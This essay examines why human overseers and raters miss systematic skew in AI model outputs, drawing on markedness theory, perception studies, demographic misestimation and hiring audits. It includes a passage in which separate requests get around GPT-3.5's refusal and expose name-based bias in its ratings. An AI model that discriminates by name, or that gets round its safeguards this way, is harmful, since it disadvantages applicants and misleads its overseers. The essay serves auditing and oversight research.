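# Unmarked defaults: why human overseers miss systematic skew in AI model outputs

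## What is an unmarked default, and when is a model's output skewed?

An unmarked default is the option that people treat as normal and therefore leave unnamed. The term comes from linguistics, and sociologists later applied it to categories such as race, sex and sexual orientation. AI assistants also have unmarked defaults in the people they write about, the political positions they lean towards, and their tone. Developers rely largely on human judgement to catch faults in an assistant's output, but reviewers often miss skewed defaults.

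Suppose someone asks an assistant a hundred times for a short story about a surgeon, each time in a fresh conversation. (The figures here are invented.) In eighty of the stories the surgeon is a man. Ninety-five never mention the surgeon's race, and in the other five the surgeon is black or Asian. There is nothing wrong with a story about a male surgeon or with one that doesn't mention race, so an editor who read only one of these stories would probably not object to either choice. To see the pattern, the editor would have to read many of the stories and count.

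### The mark in linguistics

In *Taken for Granted* (2018), Zerubavel dates the idea to 1930, when the linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy wrote to his colleague Roman Jakobson about pairs of speech sounds in which one has a feature the other lacks. For example, the vocal cords vibrate for *d* but not for *t*, and air passes through the nose for *m* but not for *b*. Trubetzkoy said the sound with the feature bears a "mark" and the other is markless.

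The sounds alone don't determine which member of a pair is marked, as Haspelmath (2006) points out in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*. Speakers usually pronounce *t* with more tension than *d*, so one could just as well say that *t* is marked for tenseness. Trubetzkoy decided such cases by looking at how the pair works within a particular language. In German, the contrast disappears at the end of a syllable, where only *t* occurs, so *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) sound the same. The sound that remains, here *t*, is the unmarked one. According to Bybee (2010), in *Markedness*, Trubetzkoy also predicted that unmarked sounds would be more frequent in running speech, even after allowing for positions where the contrast disappears.

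Jakobson extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary in 1932. One of his examples was the Russian pair *osël*, "donkey", and *oslica*, "female donkey", of which only the second specifies a sex. English "lion" and "lioness" work the same way. "Lioness" names only the female, while "lion" names the species in "lions hunt at night" and the male in "a lion and two lionesses". In Haspelmath's wording of Jakobson's point, the contrast is between A and indifference between A and non-A. *Marked and unmarked* (Waugh 1982) calls the species reading the zero-interpretation, on which the feature is irrelevant, and the male reading the minus-interpretation, on which the feature is absent.

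With adjectives too, the unmarked word covers the whole scale as well as one end of it. In Zerubavel's example, "How tall is Harry?" leaves Harry's height open, while "How short is Harry?" suggests that he is short.

This double role makes an unmarked term ambiguous. "Lion" can mean a lion of either sex or only a male, and often only the context shows which. Similarly, "the surgeon" in a story doesn't specify race, but a reader who pictures the surgeon has to supply one. A neutral description can therefore leave the reader with a quite specific picture.

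### From grammar to social categories

Jakobson thought that the asymmetry ran through culture as well as language, and his student and collaborator Waugh worked this out half a century later. Her 1982 article ends with pairs from outside grammar, including blackness and whiteness, and homosexuality and heterosexuality. Waugh argued that scholars of signs had relied too heavily on the model of speech sounds and would do better with the model of word meaning. That seems right for social pairs, because the unmarked term often has both a general and a narrower meaning, as "lion" does. "Americans" can mean all citizens, or only those whom nobody would describe with a hyphen. McConnell-Ginet (2020), in *Marking/Erasing*, gives "hyphenated Americans" as a typical case of marking, in which speakers add a modifier for the group they regard as special and use the bare noun for the rest.

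Brekhus (2024), in *Marked and Unmarked*, describes bringing the distinction into sociology in the 1990s, using Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* as an illustration. Hester Prynne's neighbours make her wear an "A" for adulteress, but none of them has to wear an "ML" for "marital loyalist". Brekhus later met the same asymmetry while studying gay men in the suburbs. People often asked whether Brekhus was gay, but never whether Brekhus was suburban.

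In *Sociology of the unmarked* (1998), Brekhus argued that American sociologists had the same habit, giving most of their attention to what was already politically salient or uncommon, although the unmarked makes up the vast majority of social life. The article proposes three remedies: reversing the usual pattern by describing what normally goes unnamed; marking everything, so that every position on a scale gets the same amount of detail; and looking at the same phenomenon from several vantage points. Training in observation is evidently not enough by itself. Zerubavel cites two anthropologists, Daniel Miller and Sophie Woodward, who spent about six months studying why people wear blue jeans before it occurred to them that the ordinariness of jeans might be the main finding.

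Zerubavel looks for missing labels. English speakers say "male nurse", "working mom" and "openly gay", but seldom "female nurse", "working dad" or "openly straight". A Google search returned 3,740,000 hits for "openly gay" and 32,800 for "openly straight", and 8,520,000 for "working mom" and 117,000 for "working dad". Some of the book's other pairs are hardly fair tests, such as "seafood" and "landfood", because "landfood" is barely a word. Search-engine counts are also rough, but the gap between "openly gay" and "openly straight" is more than a hundred to one, which is too large to blame on counting errors.

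These counts can mislead anyone who wants to measure defaults, because the more common phrase names the less common trait. Writers mention that someone is openly gay because they assume that most people are straight, and they leave straightness out for the same reason. Someone who searched the hundred surgeon stories for racial labels would find "black" and "Asian" a handful of times and "white" perhaps never, and might conclude that the assistant favours minority characters. That search would miss the default, which is in the ninety-five stories with no racial label.

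What counts as unmarked also depends on the setting. Tannen, in the essay *Marked Women, Unmarked Men*, describes an academic meeting where a few of the men had beards, which might have stood out in a business setting but did not there. Zerubavel notes that Israeli newspapers have correspondents for "Arab affairs" but none for "Jewish affairs". When two people who grew up with different defaults read the same text, one may therefore notice a choice that the other misses.

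### Twelve senses of one word

By the time sociologists borrowed the term "marked", linguists were using it in many senses. Haspelmath counts twelve and sorts them into four groups: complexity, difficulty, abnormality, and a set of properties that are supposed to occur together. A linguist may call the English past tense marked because it has the ending *-ed*, the plural marked because it takes more mental effort to process, and a word order marked because it occurs only in negative sentences. Haspelmath says that many linguists who use the word in one sense seem unaware of the others, and that the confusion causes real problems when someone shifts between senses. One author called the concept "female hippo" marked, though it is only less familiar than "mare", not more complex in meaning.

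Haspelmath concludes that linguists should drop the term. Very often it means only "rare", and they should say that instead. Frequency also explains many of the patterns that linguists had attributed to markedness. Joseph Greenberg's counts from the 1960s, summarised by Bybee, fit this view. Singular nouns outnumber plurals by about three to one in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts, and languages tend to leave the singular without an ending. Frisian provides stronger evidence. When speakers evened out irregular differences between singular and plural stems, they usually kept the singular form, but they kept the plural for things that come in pairs or groups, such as horns, stairs and geese. One would expect this exception if frequency explains the pattern, but not if the singular is unmarked by its nature.

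Bybee agrees that the terms have become too general to be scientifically useful, but insists that the asymmetries are real and need explaining. Comrie's definition in *Markedness* shows how loose the terms are, describing the unmarked value as "more usual, more expected, more natural". An old comparison quoted in *Phonological Markedness and Distinctive Features* suggests why these properties tend to occur together. Black writing stands out on white paper because there is less of it, and in the same way the more frequent member of a pair becomes the background for the other.

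But in social categories they do not always occur together. Men are about half of the population, yet the United States has a Women's National Basketball Association and no league with "Men's" in its name. Men's share of the population cannot explain that difference. Zerubavel gives two explanations for why something goes unmarked, that it is common and that it belongs to a dominant group, and does not really choose between them. McConnell-Ginet allows for both by saying that what goes unmarked is what people expect "statistically or normatively".

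Haspelmath's advice to say which property is meant is also sound for AI outputs, and three properties are enough. An option is *unnamed* if the text gives it no label, *expected* if a speaker, reader or model assumes it when nothing is specified, and *frequent* if it appears in most of the outputs. "Unmarked" covers the first two together, so an unmarked default is the option that people or models assume when there is no label. That option may or may not be frequent. Each property needs a different test. For the surgeon stories, a text search would show which traits go unnamed. Asking readers to describe the surgeon they pictured would show what they expect, and asking the assistant to describe the same surgeon would show what the model assumes by default. Measuring frequency would require counting how many outputs contain each option.

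### Skew and error

A skew is a consistent departure of many outputs from a stated reference distribution, the spread of outputs used for comparison, even if each output is acceptable alone. For example, if a hundred stories each feature a surgeon and eighty of the surgeons are men, the skew is thirty percentage points relative to an equal split between men and women. The same stories show no skew in sex if the reference is the workforce of a country where men make up eighty per cent of surgeons. Which reference is right is partly a dispute about values, but "skewed" has no definite meaning until someone states a reference.

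For political questions, the reference is often equal treatment of two sides rather than a population share. An auditor might ask an assistant for the best case for a tax rise, then for the best case against it, and compare the length, warmth and number of caveats of the two answers. A difference in a single pair proves little, but if the answers on one side are longer and less hedged over several hundred topics, the assistant is skewed relative to equal treatment.

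The definition includes the word "consistent" to exclude results that are due to chance. If an assistant chose the surgeon's sex by a fair coin flip, the surgeon would be a man in at least 7 of 10 stories about one time in six, but in at least 80 of 100 stories less than once in a billion times.

An error, unlike a skew, can be established from a single answer. If the surgeon in a story opens the left side of the abdomen to take out a normally placed appendix, a reader who knows some anatomy can spot the mistake, and correcting the sentence fixes it. The hundred stories contain thirty more male surgeons than an even split would, but nothing in any story identifies it as one of the thirty. Changing one of them by hand would leave the assistant just as likely to write the next story about a man. So a reviewer who checks the stories one at a time could judge each one correctly and still report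 no faults.

Skews and unmarked defaults can also occur separately. If an assistant wrote stories in which eighty surgeons in a hundred had red hair, and said so each time, its output would be badly skewed relative to any plausible reference. A reader would probably notice by the fourth or fifth story, because red hair is marked. Readers also bring defaults to texts that have no skew. The difficult cases arise when outputs lean towards the option that people already assume.

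### Overseers, and why they might miss it

An overseer is anyone whose judgement is meant to catch faults in a model's output. Overseers differ in how much of that output they see. A user sees one conversation. A reviewer in a company may see a model's recommendation about one job applicant and accept or overrule it. A rater, who scores or compares outputs at a developer's request, typically sees one prompt and two answers. An evaluator who tests a model before release can collect thousands of answers and tabulate them.

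Raters are especially important because their choices are used to train the model. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data. The developer uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will like, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. A slight liking for stories about male surgeons can enter the assistant this way, even if no rater ever put it into words. If raters never penalise a default that the model picked up from its original training text, the comparisons contain nothing that would correct it. Developers now also use LLM judges, language models that score other models' outputs, for some of the comparisons, and these may have the same defaults as the assistant.

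There are three main explanations of why overseers let a skew through.

According to the matching account, overseers miss skew when it agrees with their own defaults. A rater who pictures surgeons as men, for example, finds nothing odd in another male surgeon. If this is correct, overseers with different defaults will report the skew in the same stories more often, and a rater who misses a skew towards men will notice an equal skew towards women.

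The deference account is that overseers accept a model's outputs, whichever way they are skewed, because they trust the model or because overruling it takes effort. If this is right, overseers would accept outputs skewed towards women as readily as outputs skewed towards men, and they would object more often if they believed a person had produced the outputs.

According to the aggregation account, overseers miss the skew because it exists only across many outputs and they see outputs one at a time. The account predicts that people who report no skew while reading single stories will report it once they see all hundred stories side by side, or a simple tally. This should hold whatever their own defaults are and whoever they think wrote the stories.

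One experiment could in principle separate these three explanations. Researchers would first measure raters' assumptions about surgeons, then give them two sets of stories, one leaning towards men and the other equally far towards women. Half the raters would read the stories one at a time and the rest in a batch. Half would be told that an AI wrote the stories, and the rest that a person did. Matching should appear as an interaction between the rater's assumptions and the direction of the lean, deference as an effect of the stated author, and aggregation as an effect of the batch. All three explanations could be true at once, in which case it would be useful to know how large each effect is.

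Such an experiment would have to ask each rater whether they noticed the pattern and whether they consider it a fault. A rater who sees the tally of eighty men and replies that most surgeons are men has noticed the pattern but is judging it against a different reference, the actual makeup of the profession. Showing that rater more stories at once will not change the answer.

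## Why do people overlook what fits their own norm?

A guessing game about film stars is probably the most direct test of whether people overlook a default they hold themselves. Peter Hegarty, a psychologist at the University of Surrey, showed players three actors and asked what they had in common. Some players saw Halle Berry, Morgan Freeman and Eddie Murphy, while others saw Colin Firth, Kate Winslet and Jim Carrey. Players could name more actors, find out whether each fitted the rule, and guess again. To win, the first group had to say that the actors were all black, and the second group that they were all white.

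Medical Xpress' *Difficulty in noticing that white people are white, new study finds* describes a test in which 90 per cent of players worked out that Berry, Freeman and Murphy were all black, taking less than seven minutes on average. Only 25 per cent worked out that Firth, Winslet and Carrey were all white before the game ended at twenty minutes.

In *On the failure to notice that White people are White*, Hegarty (2017) adapted the game from a task Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and let them test their guesses by proposing other triples. The rule was "any three ascending numbers", but many people settled on something narrower, such as even numbers going up in twos. They kept proposing triples that fitted their guess and were told "yes", though a "no" would have taught them more.

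The same problem arises with white film stars. A player who thinks the rule is that Firth, Winslet and Carrey have all made romantic films might suggest Hugh Grant and then Julia Roberts, and would hear "yes" both times for a reason unrelated to romance. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the stars who come to a player's mind are white. The player then has about a one in three chance of naming ten actors without hearing "no". If the examples are Berry, Freeman and Murphy instead, the player will usually hear "no" by the first or second name. So a player who never thinks of whiteness is also unlikely to discover it by chance.

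Some of the asymmetry is good reasoning. If nine in ten stars are white, three stars picked at random will all be white 73 per cent of the time, so there is no coincidence to explain. Three black stars would be a striking coincidence, so a sensible player would try race early. But this reasoning doesn't account for another result. When participants saw one white actor with three black actors and had to say what made the white actor unusual in the group, fewer than 5 per cent mentioned being white, even though race set that actor apart. Embarrassment about race seems an unlikely explanation, because nine in ten players were willing to say "black".

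Across six studies with 841 participants, Hegarty also looked for what would help players find the white rule. Neither clues from similar puzzles nor making the actors' whiteness more informative made much difference. Players were most likely to find the rule after a negative case, in which they learned that a black actor did not fit it, whether they or the experimenter had named that actor. Contrast cases of this kind can also serve as an oversight tool. In the last study, participants correctly predicted that the white rule would be harder to find but had little idea how much a negative case would tell them, so people can evidently know that they overlook the norm without knowing how to check for it.

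White and non-white players had equal difficulty, possibly because people of any race who watch Hollywood films come to expect a white star. If so, the game supports the matching account, since players quickly found the trait that departed from their default and mostly missed the one that agreed with it. It also suggests that black raters may not catch what white raters miss. A developer who wants raters with different defaults would then have to measure those defaults, because recruiting raters of different races may not be enough.

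### Presence and absence

The asymmetry may start in perception. People find a Q among Os faster than an O among Qs, because the Q has a stroke that the O lacks. They are also generally quicker and more confident when reporting that something is present than that it is absent. If a marked trait works like the extra stroke, people would overlook the norm because absences are harder to notice.

Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested how far this difficulty extends. They committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, and predicted that the asymmetry would appear wherever people assume one state by default. In six experiments, each with at least 106 participants after exclusions, a shape appeared for a twentieth of a second, followed by a masking pattern. Participants chose which of two shapes they had seen, then resized a circle to show how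 confident they were.

Four of the pairs differed in a visual feature, such as the stroke of the Q. The other two differed in whether the shape matched an expectation. People expect to see objects resting on the ground, so a cube tilted upwards is less expected than one tilted downwards. A backwards N is also less expected than a normal one. In a seventh experiment, added to check the method, people had to tell a faint striped pattern from random noise.

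| Shape with the feature, or the unexpected shape | Compared with | Difference in confidence (scale 0 to 1) | Difference in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | O | +0.11 | 37 ms faster |
| C | O | +0.05 | no reliable difference |
| Tilted line | Vertical line | +0.12 | 68 ms faster |
| Curved line | Straight line | +0.12 | 51 ms faster |
| Cube tilted upwards | Cube tilted downwards | 0.00 | no reliable difference |
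| Backwards N | Normal N | −0.04 | 30 ms slower |
| Striped pattern | Noise | +0.20 | 124 ms faster |

The advantage for presence held for visual features, with participants more confident in all four cases and faster in three. It did not extend to expectations. The cubes showed no difference, and with the letter N the advantage was for the normal version. Mazor and colleagues suggest that people have specialised brain systems for very familiar things such as letters and faces, which would help them with the normal N.

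The experiments also measured how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy, using the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence didn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. For the striped pattern, the score was 0.75 when people reported stripes and 0.68 when they reported noise, so they were worse at judging whether they were right about an absence. None of the six main pairs reliably showed this difference once the analysis allowed for response biases. For C and O the difference was reversed, at 0.70 for C and 0.75 for O. Mazor and colleagues had expected to find a sign of default reasoning, but concluded that this asymmetry probably has a low-level visual origin. They acknowledge that another way of making the shapes hard to see might have given different results.

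This makes perception a poor explanation for the guessing game. A white face has as much to see in it as a black one, so whiteness is not the absence of a visual feature. But people expect a film star to be white, and the advantage for presence disappeared only in the two experiments that tested expectations. The players' difficulty more likely came from which hypotheses occurred to them.

Mazor and colleagues chose the normal and backwards N because earlier studies had found that people spot a backwards N quickly among normal Ns. When they showed the letters one at a time, the advantage reversed. An unusual item may stand out mainly when people can see it next to the usual ones, though the tasks also differed in other ways, including the very short exposure.

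### Information that is not there

Ninety-five of the hundred surgeon stories never mentioned race. Consumer researchers call a similar problem omission neglect, or insensitivity to missing information. In its review of earlier work, *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) explains that people who know only a few facts about a product often form strong opinions and hold them confidently. They ought to form moderate opinions and want to know more.

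When a description leaves out information, people may not notice the gap, or they may fill it with a guess that agrees with what they already know, for example by assuming that a beautiful product also works well. A reader who pictures a white surgeon when the story gives no race is making a similar guess.

In their first experiment, Mantel and colleagues told 39 students that a pen wrote smoothly, worked on many surfaces, had a special grip and did not skip. They left out four other important features, including whether the ink smeared and how durable the tip was. Students in a neutral mood rated their interest in buying the pen at 5.0 on a seven-point scale. They later rated the missing features at 5.1, not far below the 5.8 they gave the described ones. Students put in a good mood by a word-association task gave 3.8 for buying and 4.3 for the missing features. Mantel and colleagues take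 these lower ratings as a sign that a good mood helps people notice omissions. This evidence is rather indirect and comes from a small sample, so I would put more weight on the earlier finding that people rarely notice omissions without help.

 

People are more sensitive to gaps when they get an explicit cue that something is missing or when they know the subject well. Someone who knows bicycles well has criteria in mind before reading an advertisement for one, so they can tell which criteria it leaves out.

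Unmarked defaults are harder to catch in this way. A shopper who learns that the description never mentioned smearing will probably agree that it should have, but a reader who learns that a story never gave the surgeon's race may reply that there was no reason to give it. Someone also has to think of the missing trait before anyone can cue a reader to look for it.

### Why people overestimate minorities

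If people notice minorities more readily than the norm, they might also misjudge how common each is. In surveys they do misjudge it, though psychologists disagree about why. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* describes a poll in which Americans estimated on average that 41 per cent of the population is black, when the actual figure was 12 per cent. They also thought 30 per cent of Americans live in New York City, when the actual figure was 3 per cent. When YouGov repeated part of the poll in 2025 with 3,906 respondents, people again greatly overestimated small groups.

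In *Minority salience and the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, Kardosh, Sklar and colleagues (2022) argue that members of minorities attract attention because they are uncommon and often unexpected. In 12 experiments with 942 participants, people from both the majority and the minority overestimated the number of minority faces, both in perception and in memory. The researchers call this an "illusion of diversity" and found that it lowered support for policies that promote diversity.

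In one of these experiments, white Americans overestimated the number of black faces in a mostly white display by more than the number of white faces in a mostly black one. Kardosh and colleagues inferred that knowing who is a minority in society adds to the effect. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, pointed out that the faces had appeared on a white background, where darker faces stand out more. They reran the experiment on white and black backgrounds with 199 participants, and the asymmetry depended on the background colour. They got the same pattern in experiments with 195 participants that replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs. Gayet and colleagues accept that people overestimate whatever is rare in a display, including blue marbles among red ones, but they dispute that social knowledge makes the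 error larger.

A third group of researchers thinks that much of the error arises when people turn an impression into a number. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, compare this to estimating the height of an unfamiliar tree species after seeing three very tall examples. A sensible observer would guess that the species is tall, but not quite as tall as those three, because most trees are shorter and the sample may be unusual. Someone asked what share of the US population is Cambodian American, which is about 0.07 per cent, has similar reasons to guess higher than their experience suggests. People who are unsure of a proportion therefore move their estimate towards what they expect of proportions in general, so they overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones even if their information is unbiased.

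Landy and colleagues add that people seem to think about proportions as odds, comparing the group with everyone else. A simple version of the idea takes a weighted average on the scale of log-odds:

log-odds(estimate) = *w* × log-odds(true share) + (1 − *w*) × log-odds(expected share)

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to what they know about the group. If the expected share is 50 per cent, its log-odds are zero and the last term drops out. With *w* set to 0.2 for illustration, a true share of 12 per cent becomes an estimate of 40 per cent, and 3 per cent becomes 33 per cent. These are close to the poll's figures of 41 per cent for black Americans and 30 per cent for New Yorkers, although one is a racial group and the other the population of a city. A true majority of 80 per cent becomes an estimate of 57 per cent.

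*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. Rescaling explained much of the error and did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups. People made the same mistakes about the share of Americans who hold a valid passport or own a washing machine, which is hard to attribute to prejudice or media coverage.

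Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, replied with two results from the face experiments. First, when 45 per cent of the faces were black, participants' average estimate was above 50 per cent. Rescaling 45 per cent towards an expected share of 50 per cent or less cannot give an estimate above 50 per cent, and the formula above gives 49. Second, people overestimated black faces more than white faces when each made up 25 per cent of the display. Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling probably contributes too, particularly where nothing draws attention to the group, as with people who live east of the Mississippi.

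The estimates above 50 per cent are good evidence that rescaling is not the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence of a social cause, because dark faces that stand out from a pale background could also push an estimate past 50 per cent. The result at 25 per cent comes from the experiment that Gayet and colleagues criticised. Kardosh and Sklar also cite a preregistered replication, but it resolves the criticism only if both sets of faces were equally easy to see. Rescaling seems to explain most of the error in national surveys, while visual salience adds some error when people look at actual faces.

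Other researchers do report a social effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* summarises work by Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick, who found that people overestimate the presence of groups they see as a threat to their values. This resembles the hostile media effect, in which partisans on both sides think the same news report is slanted against them.

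### Judging a set of images

Suppose an image generator produces twenty portraits of surgeons, four of which show Black surgeons, and the stated reference is six in twenty. A viewer has to judge, without counting, whether the set meets that reference.

If minority faces are salient, the four black surgeons will seem like more than four, and the viewer may well approve the set. Asking for a verbal judgement instead of a number would not help, because the impression itself is wrong. If the error comes from rescaling, the impression could be accurate and only the number too high. The viewer should then still be able to say which of two sets has more black surgeons, since rescaling moves estimates towards the middle without changing their order. The effect of rescaling should also be weaker than in a national survey, because there is less uncertainty with twenty portraits in view. If Gayet and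 colleagues are right, the answer may also depend on whether the background is white or dark.

Under all three explanations, a viewer could think a set skewed towards white surgeons is more balanced than it is. Counting the portraits would avoid the problem whichever explanation is correct.

Viewers take in the rough make-up of a group very quickly. The review *Feminist Social Vision* describes an experiment in which people saw sets of faces for half a second and judged how sexist each group was. The more men in a set, the more sexist people thought the group was, and male and female raters differed little in this. A viewer would probably notice at a glance that all twenty surgeons in a set were men, but it is much harder to tell whether four or six of them were black.

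### Failing to report and failing to see

So far, we have assumed that people who don't mention something haven't noticed it. Research on inattentional blindness, people's failure to report something in plain view while they are busy with another task, gives reason to doubt this. In the best-known experiment, about half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes did not report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

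*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with a total of 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line also appeared, and the researchers then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. 28.6 per cent said no. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6 per cent of those who had said no chose correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This could happen if about 27 per cent of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if many of them had a faint impression of the line.

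Later experiments included trials with no extra object, to measure how readily people say yes. In the fifth experiment, 71 per cent of people said they had noticed something when there was an object, and about 7 per cent said so when there was none. Nartker and colleagues calculated the bias towards "yes" or "no" as *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], where *H* and *F* are those two rates and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Zero would mean no bias. The result was 0.45, a clear bias towards "no".

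People may show this caution because they doubt that what they saw counts as unusual, worry that they will have to identify it, or fear that the researchers will think they neglected the main task. Raters could have similar reasons. Someone whose job is to pick the more helpful of two stories may notice that the surgeons are usually men and still leave the comment box empty. Asking directly whether more of the surgeons were men or women might reveal observations that an open question misses.

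This comparison has limits. Nartker and colleagues gave each person one critical trial and measured sensitivity across the whole group, so the results don't show which individuals had seen something. A red line is also an unexpected object, whereas people expect an unmarked default. And under-reporting can hardly explain the guessing game, because players who had noticed that the actors were white could have won by saying so.

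### From film stars to model output

Hegarty's players knew there was a rule and had twenty minutes to find it. A rater comparing two stories about a surgeon has no reason to suspect a rule and moves on once one story seems better, so in that respect raters are likely to do worse than the players did. But raters can reread a story as often as they like, while the participants who judged letters saw each one for a twentieth of a second.

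Text also differs from pictures. Anyone who looks at a photograph of Colin Firth can see that he is white, even if they don't think to say so. If a story never mentions the surgeon's race, readers have no such detail to notice. The research on omissions is closer to this situation, but a missing fact about a pen is much easier to define than a missing perspective in a political answer or a tone of voice the assistant could have used.

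None of these experiments asked people to judge something they believed a machine had made, so they can't show how much trust in the machine matters. Most of them also gave people more to compare than raters usually have. The players saw three actors together and learned more with each name they tried, and the participants who estimated proportions had seen many faces.

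## Why can a skew not be seen one answer at a time?

An overseer with no blind spots could still miss a skew, because a single answer seldom contains enough information to reveal one. Researchers who study hiring discrimination faced this problem long before language models existed. A rejected applicant rarely learns who else applied, and an employer can usually point to some real difference between the candidates. Researchers solved this with the correspondence audit, in which they send employers matched applications that differ in one feature, such as the applicant's name, and compare the outcomes.

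### Matched résumés

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They took names that were far more common among babies of one race, white or black, than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively black in the records but don't sound that way to many people. For each job advertisement they usually sent four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one of each pair a black-sounding name.

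Résumés with white-sounding names got a callback 9.65 per cent of the time and those with black-sounding names 6.45 per cent, or about 235 callbacks against 157 for 2,435 résumés in each group. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight extra years of experience would. The names were assigned to résumés at random, so they must have caused the gap.

The results for single advertisements look much less damning. Of 1,323 employers, 1,103 called nobody, 63 called equal numbers from both groups, 111 called more white-named applicants, and 46 called more black-named ones. If reasons unrelated to race favor each group equally often, they would also explain about 46 of the 111, leaving an excess of 65. But an investigator could not tell from any employer's reply whether that employer was one of the 65. An employer who called Emily and not Lakisha had read two different résumés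 and may have preferred Emily's for good reasons.

With four applications per advertisement, the audit could show that employers as a group favoured white-sounding names, but not which employers did. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) therefore applied to the same companies repeatedly. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, with eight applications for each job and up to 125 jobs per company. Employers replied to 24 per cent of applications, and a distinctively black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

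The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that black-named applicants lost to discrimination. Yet even with up to a thousand applications per company, Kline and colleagues could identify only 23 companies as discriminating against black applicants while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5 per cent. Assuming independent applications, a gap measured on 500 applications from each group has a standard error of about 2.7 points, larger than the average gap.

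Adding up more results can also hide a skew. Men and women had equal chances of a reply on average, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women. An assistant that wrote most surgeons as men and most nurses as women could likewise show no skew in a tally of all its characters.

### How many answers are enough?

An auditor can work out in advance how many outputs a test needs. By the usual convention, the test should give a false alarm in only 5 per cent of cases where there is no skew, and have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a skew of a given size. This chance is the test's power. To compare one rate with a fixed reference, the number of outputs is approximately

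*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the reference rate and *p*₁ is the model's true rate. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the distances on a normal curve for the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. If 60 per cent of the surgeons in an assistant's stories are men and the reference is 50 per cent, the top of the fraction is (0.980 + 0.412)², or about 1.94, and the bottom is 0.01, so the auditor needs about 194 stories.

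Comparing two measured rates takes more outputs, because both rates are uncertain. The number in each group is then approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For callback rates of 9.65 and 6.45 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.001024, or about 1,130 applications per group. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about twice that many.

| Skew to detect | Outputs needed |
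|---|---|
| 80% against a reference of 50% | about 20 |
| 60% against a reference of 50% | about 194 |
| 55% against a reference of 50% | about 780 |
| Callback rates of 9.65% and 6.45% | about 1,130 in each group |
| Reply rates 2.1 points apart, averaging 24% | about 6,500 in each group |

A reviewer who reads twenty stories and tallies them without error would need to count at least fifteen men, or at most five, for the result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true rate of men is 60 per cent, the chance of such a count is only 13 per cent. A skew in hiring decisions is even harder to see. If the reviewer sees ten applications from each group and the callback rates are those from Boston and Chicago, white-named applicants will get more callbacks in about 42 per cent of such samples. Black-named applicants will get more in 23 per cent, and the rest will be ties.

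A reviewer who counts can detect a large skew in a small sample. When eighty surgeons in a hundred are men, twenty stories give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the skew. The aggregation account therefore explains missed small skews much better than missed large ones. If a reviewer has read twenty such stories and reports nothing, the sample was probably big enough, and it's more likely that they didn't count or that the pattern matched what they expected.

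Small skews still matter when a system makes many decisions. Across a million applications from the disadvantaged group, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in reply rates means 21,000 fewer replies.

### Swapping names in prompts

Language models are in some ways easier to audit than employers. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to rate 18 fictitious candidates for each of 1,920 Belgian vacancies. The 34,560 requests took about eight hours, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan's fieldwork took ten months.

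Lippens sent GPT-3.5 each CV in a separate request. The model had no memory of earlier candidates, so the CVs for a vacancy could be identical apart from the name, which a human recruiter would have noticed. Separate requests also got around the model's safeguards. It refused to discriminate when Lippens showed it two nearly identical candidates together and told it to judge them by ethnicity, but the names still affected its ratings when it received one CV at a time.

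When two applications differ only in the candidate's name, an auditor can focus on the pairs in which the model's two decisions differ. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 such pairs each and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94.2 per cent of pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 per cent of the total.

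Someone going through these pairs would find a split decision in about one of every seventeen, and nearly a third of the splits would favour the black-named candidate. An auditor would need about 970 pairs to have the usual 80 per cent power to detect the skew. In real use there is no second copy of the candidate, so a reviewer sees only half of a pair.

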